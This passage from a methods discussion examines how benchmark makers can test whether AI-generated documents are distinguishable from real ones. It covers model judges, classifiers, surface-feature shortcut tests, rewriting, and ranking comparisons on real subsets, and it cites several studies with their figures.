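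The number of generated reviews the judge correctly identified fell from 5 to 1 to 0. In the last round it labelled only four reviews as generated, and all four were real. A judge that labels every review as real will score 50% on a balanced set, even if the generated reviews are very bad. This judge's near-chance accuracy therefore reflects how rarely it labelled reviews as generated more than the quality of the writing.

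A round of 60 reviews is also too small to show that a judge is guessing. Aperstein and Apartsin had set a range of 40% to 60%, but even if the judge had scored exactly 50%, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about 38% to 62%. They therefore do not claim that the reviews are indistinguishable.

A separate test confirms that they are not. GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, was 93% accurate on whole reviews, labelling 97.5% of the generated reviews and 15% of the real ones as generated. On single sentences, it was only 60% accurate. When the researchers joined sentences from different real reviews into longer texts, GPT-5.4 labelled just 19% of them as generated, so mixing topics in one text doesn't explain the high rate for generated reviews. More likely, weak signs in each sentence add up over a whole review.

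Overall accuracy can also hide a judge's ability to detect generated text. Porada and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 100 meeting transcripts, 50 real and 50 generated, one at a time. It was right 59% of the time and labeled 91 of them real. The nine it labeled generated were all generated, which would happen by chance only about once in 760 attempts. Researchers should therefore report how often a judge catches generated items and how often it wrongly flags real ones, as well as overall accuracy.

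The judge model should also come from a different company than the writer model. Porada and colleagues had one Claude model write, revise and judge the transcripts. It usually rated them indistinguishable from real ones in the first round, even though they still had obvious signs of their origin that Gemini kept detecting.

The judge's task can also change during optimisation. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) generated harmful or off-topic queries to train small models that protect company chatbots. They asked a judge to distinguish these from real queries, which were all harmless. When a program optimised both the generator's and the judge's prompts, the judge gradually switched from assessing whether queries were real to assessing whether they were safe. The researchers then kept the judge's prompt fixed.

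### Training a classifier

A trained classifier can find patterns that people and model judges overlook. The benchmark maker collects real and generated documents on the same questions, trains a classifier to separate them, and tests it on held-out documents. An AUROC near 0.5 means this classifier separates them little or no better than chance.

The test documents should cover different questions from the training documents. Otherwise, a classifier trained on pages about the invented lighthouse at Harnow might learn that any page about Harnow is generated. The real documents must also be of the same type as the generated ones, or the classifier may separate the two by genre, as the one trained on student reports partly did.

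If several models wrote the documents, the benchmark maker should also leave out all the text by one model, train on the rest and test on the text left out. This shows whether the signs are common to many models or specific to a few. Aperstein and Apartsin ran a similar test, but with a classifier that detects which topics a review covers. They trained it on GPT-written reviews and tested it on reviews by other models. Its F1 score was 0.28 on reviews from the original collection, 0.32 on both GLM's and Llama's, and 0.23 on Gemini's. The classifier had evidently learned more than just GPT's habits, although some of the sets may have been easier than others.

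The result depends on the strength of the classifier. A weak one may miss obvious signs, while a strong one will probably find some difference in any large collection. As a control, the benchmark maker can train the same classifier to separate two sets of real documents, such as pages from two search engines. If it separates those about as well as it separates real from generated pages, the generated pages differ from real ones no more than the two real sets differ from each other.

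### Realistic documents can still distort a score

None of these checks compares true documents with false ones. Suppose a model writes a long article for every true answer and a short one for every false answer, all equally convincing. Each article could pass for a real page, so the benchmark would do well on all of these checks, but a reader could get every question right by trusting the longer article.

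Benchmark text can also be recognizably artificial without affecting the results much. The generated questions in *K-BROWSECOMP* were easy to tell from human-written ones, yet both sets ranked models in nearly the same order. One model wrote every passage in *FutureBench*, so a reader couldn't use the passages' origin to find the false ones, though a classifier could probably tell the passages from web pages. A benchmark therefore also needs tests of whether its artificial features affect the results.

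### Predicting the label from surface features

A direct test is to try to predict the right answers without the content. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on eight features of each citation, including its year, its number of authors, the length of its title and whether it had a DOI, the standard identifier for a publication. They withheld the title itself and the authors' names. The classifier correctly labelled 58.8% of citations as valid or faulty, compared with 54.2% for always choosing the more common label. This gain of 4.6 points was below the five-point minimum they had set for a usable shortcut, so they concluded that there was none.

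That conclusion is slightly too strong. With 1,119 citations, the gain of 4.6 points has a rough 95% range of 1.7 to 7.5 points, so these features predict the label a little, and the true gain may exceed the limit. The limit is also a matter of judgment, since a five-point advantage could easily change the order of two systems with similar scores.

The classifier could also have missed signs in the wording. GPT-5.1 caught 85% of the faulty citations made by altering real ones, but only 66% of those written by a language model. Kim and colleagues suggest that a program's alterations leave traces that the language model's citations lack. The language model's citations may be harder to catch for other reasons, but either way, a test on eight features provides little evidence about such traces.

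In a retrieval benchmark, the features could include each document's length, hedging, predictability, web address, and use of words that models favour. The classifier should train on documents for some questions, then predict the labels of documents for other questions. A benchmark maker could also give a language model the full documents without the questions, much as Schuster and colleagues gave BERT claims without the evidence. This finds more shortcuts, but the results are harder to interpret because a false document may contain an absurd claim that a good reader should reject.

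### Rewriting true and false documents alike

If true documents come from the web and a model wrote the false ones, a benchmark maker can have one model rewrite all of them with the same prompt. Every document then has the same final writer, so the most obvious signs of origin no longer predict the label. Matched training data, described earlier, relies on the same principle.

Rewriting can also test whether a system relies on signs of a document's origin. If the system scores much lower on the rewritten documents, it may have relied on such signs in the originals. A lower score doesn't prove this, because rewriting can make a document harder in other ways, or easier. Rewriting may also leave some differences in place. For example, a false document written to answer the question will probably still answer it more directly than a web page does after both are rewritten.

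The main drawback of rewriting is that it may remove the disorder of real documents. A model would probably turn the court fragments about Sapodilla Cay into a tidy paragraph on the competing claims. That paragraph would be easier to understand, so the benchmark would no longer test whether a reader can make sense of the fragments.

Rewriting can also make a document less persuasive, as it did with the harmful health pages that Amirshahi and colleagues tested. A benchmark containing only the rewritten pages would have made GPT-4.1 seem much more resistant to bad advice than it was with the originals.

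Prompting a model to make text less orderly has side effects. Porada and colleagues told their models to leave some topics unresolved and let conversations drift. Each revision also shortened the transcripts, until the researchers set a minimum length. They let the reviser delete a whole topic if the meeting seemed too efficient, and extracted each meeting's decisions and tasks only after the revisions were finished. Anyone who rewrites evidence similarly needs to check afterwards that the sentence supporting the answer is still there.

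A compromise is to rewrite a random half of the true documents and a random half of the false ones. With 500 of each, 250 true and 250 false documents would keep their original form. Rewriting would then be unrelated to a document's label, and comparing scores on the rewritten and original documents would show how much rewriting changes the results. This works only if all the documents were real to begin with. If a model wrote all the false ones, the true and false documents that were not rewritten would still differ in origin.

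### Comparing rankings on a real subset

The most direct check is to keep some real material and see whether systems rank in the same order on it as on the generated material. Kim and colleagues tested several systems on 341 citations that ChatGPT had produced for short literature reviews and that two other researchers had already checked by hand.

| System | Faults caught, main benchmark | Faults caught, ChatGPT citations | False alarms, main benchmark | False alarms, ChatGPT citations |
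|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 29.0% | 10.0% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 86.5% | 16.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 84.6% | 41.1% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.1 with a checking tool | 98.0% | 97.5% | 47.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.0% | 97.6% | 53.3% | 86.0% |

The four models without tools keep the same order on false alarms, but GPT-5.1 with a checking tool moves from fourth place to second. A journal relying on the main benchmark would probably have rejected this setup for raising too many false alarms. Kim and colleagues explain that the valid ChatGPT citations were all journal articles listed in databases, so the tool could easily confirm them. The comparison therefore reflects differences in subject and publication type as well as in how the citations arose.

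A benchmark that ranks a few retrievers in the wrong order may still lead a developer to a good one. Basch and colleagues tested ten retrievers on generated documents and on natural ones that people had annotated. When the retrievers are ranked by average score, Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.56 for news and 0.64 for peer reviews. The retriever with the best average on the generated sets came third on the natural ones, so a developer who chose it would have scored only 0.9 points below the best.

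Real material is usually scarce, which limits what this check can show. With 100 questions, a system's accuracy has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, so a real subset of that size can reveal that a system is ranked far too high or too low, but it can't put similar systems in order. The ranking studies described earlier also suggest that the check should include systems that work in different ways, since a benchmark is most likely to misrank those.

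The real subset also has to test the same task. Basch and colleagues found that having a language model filter a retriever's suggestions consistently improved results on the generated documents but barely helped on the natural sets. When people then judged suggested links between natural documents, they approved 73% of those from the combined method, more than twice the rate for strong retrievers alone. The generated tests had predicted this better than the natural sets, probably because the natural sets came from earlier projects that defined a link differently.
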